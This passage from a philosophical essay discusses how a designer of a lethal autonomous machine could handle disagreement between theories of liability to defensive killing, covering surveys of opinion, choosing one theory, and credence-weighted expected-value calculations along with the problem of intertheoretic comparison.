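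Later research suggests that "the public" may be too simple a category. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) covers six studies in which people's politics affected how many civilian deaths they would accept. The studies had thousands of participants in Israel and the United States.

### What surveys can settle

Surveys can test claims about what people believe. If a philosopher defends a theory by saying it fits common opinion, and a survey shows that it doesn't, that defence fails. Surveys that ask soldiers how they decided to fight can also help with disputes about facts. Sagan and Valentino mention interviews by the philosopher Nancy Sherman, who found that many American veterans worried about whether their war had been just. This is some evidence that soldiers think about the question, though it doesn't show how many would have refused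 to fight.

On Lazar's view, a survey cannot replace moral argument about whether a soldier is liable, because each of us has to work from our own considered judgments. He adds that if your judgments are radically out of step with everyone else's, you have some reason to revise them. The answers about the massacre show why that reason is weak, since hardly anybody would conclude from the 43 per cent figure that the killers deserved no punishment.

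The questions also differ from the one a machine would face. Someone can think that a soldier acted unethically, or belongs in prison, and still think that killing him would wrong him. To measure opinion about liability, researchers would have to ask whether killing the soldier would wrong *him*.

### Specifying a machine under disagreement

If neither argument nor surveys settle the matter, a designer could pick one theory. The machine would then be consistent, and anyone could find out which theory it applied. But any mistake in the theory would be systematic. If the designer chose Thomson's criterion and McMahan is right, the machine would normally wrong any drugged person it killed to save one other person. A government might also choose whichever theory let it do what it already wanted.

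A more cautious rule would permit killing only where the theories agree. In the table, none of the three criteria is ever stricter than culpability, so this rule is almost identical to the culpability criterion. It is therefore not neutral between the theories, since Thomson and McMahan both reject that criterion.

Holding fire also means taking a side in the disagreement. Suppose a drugged gunman is about to kill a member of the patrol, and the machine guarding her can stop him only by killing him. Thomson would permit the killing, while McMahan thinks it would be wrong. On Frowe's view, an onlooker who can save the victim without any sacrifice has to do so, which means the machine acts wrongly if it does nothing.

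The designer could instead weigh the theories by *credence*, meaning how confident she is in each, on a scale from 0 to 1. Say that her credence is 0.6 that killing the gunman is permitted and 0.4 that it is wrong. Sparing him counts 0. Killing him counts +10 if it is permitted, because it saves the patrol member, and −100 if it is wrong. The total for killing him is:

**0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34**

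This is less than 0, so the machine spares him. If the wrong counts only −10, the total is:

**0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2**

Now the machine kills him, while her credences and the facts stay the same. The decision changes when the wrong is weighted at −15, so she needs some reason to set the weight above or below that figure.

The theories don't supply a common scale. McMahan's view implies that killing the gunman is worse than sparing him, but it has no unit for measuring how much worse. If we multiplied every value in his theory by ten, it would still recommend the same acts, but it would have ten times as much influence when we added its values to those of another theory. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison, and they have no agreed solution.

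Suppose we put the theories on a common scale by counting a saved life as +10 in each. McMahan thinks an onlooker may not kill one nonresponsible person to save another, but may clearly kill one to save ten. Killing the gunman must therefore count below −10 but no lower than −100. Adding the +10 for saving the patrol member gives a total below 0 but no lower than −90. That range includes −15, so these two verdicts still don't determine what the machine should do.

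It would help to know what McMahan thinks about smaller numbers. If an onlooker could permissibly kill the gunman to save two people, the wrong would count as no worse than −10, and the machine should kill him. If killing him to save three would still be wrong, the wrong would count as −20 or worse, and the machine should spare him. But this assumes that the theories measure lives in the same unit, and that we can subtract lives saved from rights violated. Lazar says the weight of a right is neither trivial nor absolute, which is plausible but rules out only the ends of the range.

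The same calculation can include uncertainty about the facts. If there is only an even chance that the gunman is drugged, and all the theories permit killing him if he is not, the chance of doing wrong falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The totals become −12 and +6, so the answer still depends on how much the wrong counts.

A theory that almost nobody accepts could also determine the decision. If the designer assigns a credence of 0.01 to a strict pacifism on which any killing counts as −10,000, and is otherwise certain that this killing is permitted, the total is about −90. She could prevent this by capping the values, but the cap would be another number that no theory provides.

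Finally, she needs a basis for the 0.6 and the 0.4. A poll of philosophers would show only which theories they favor. If she trusts her intuitions about cases, as Lazar does about actual wars, she may be fairly confident that anyone is permitted to stop the gunman. If she cares more about consistency, the comparison with an innocent bystander may persuade her that killing the gunman is wrong. The disagreement about method therefore leads to disagreement about the credences.
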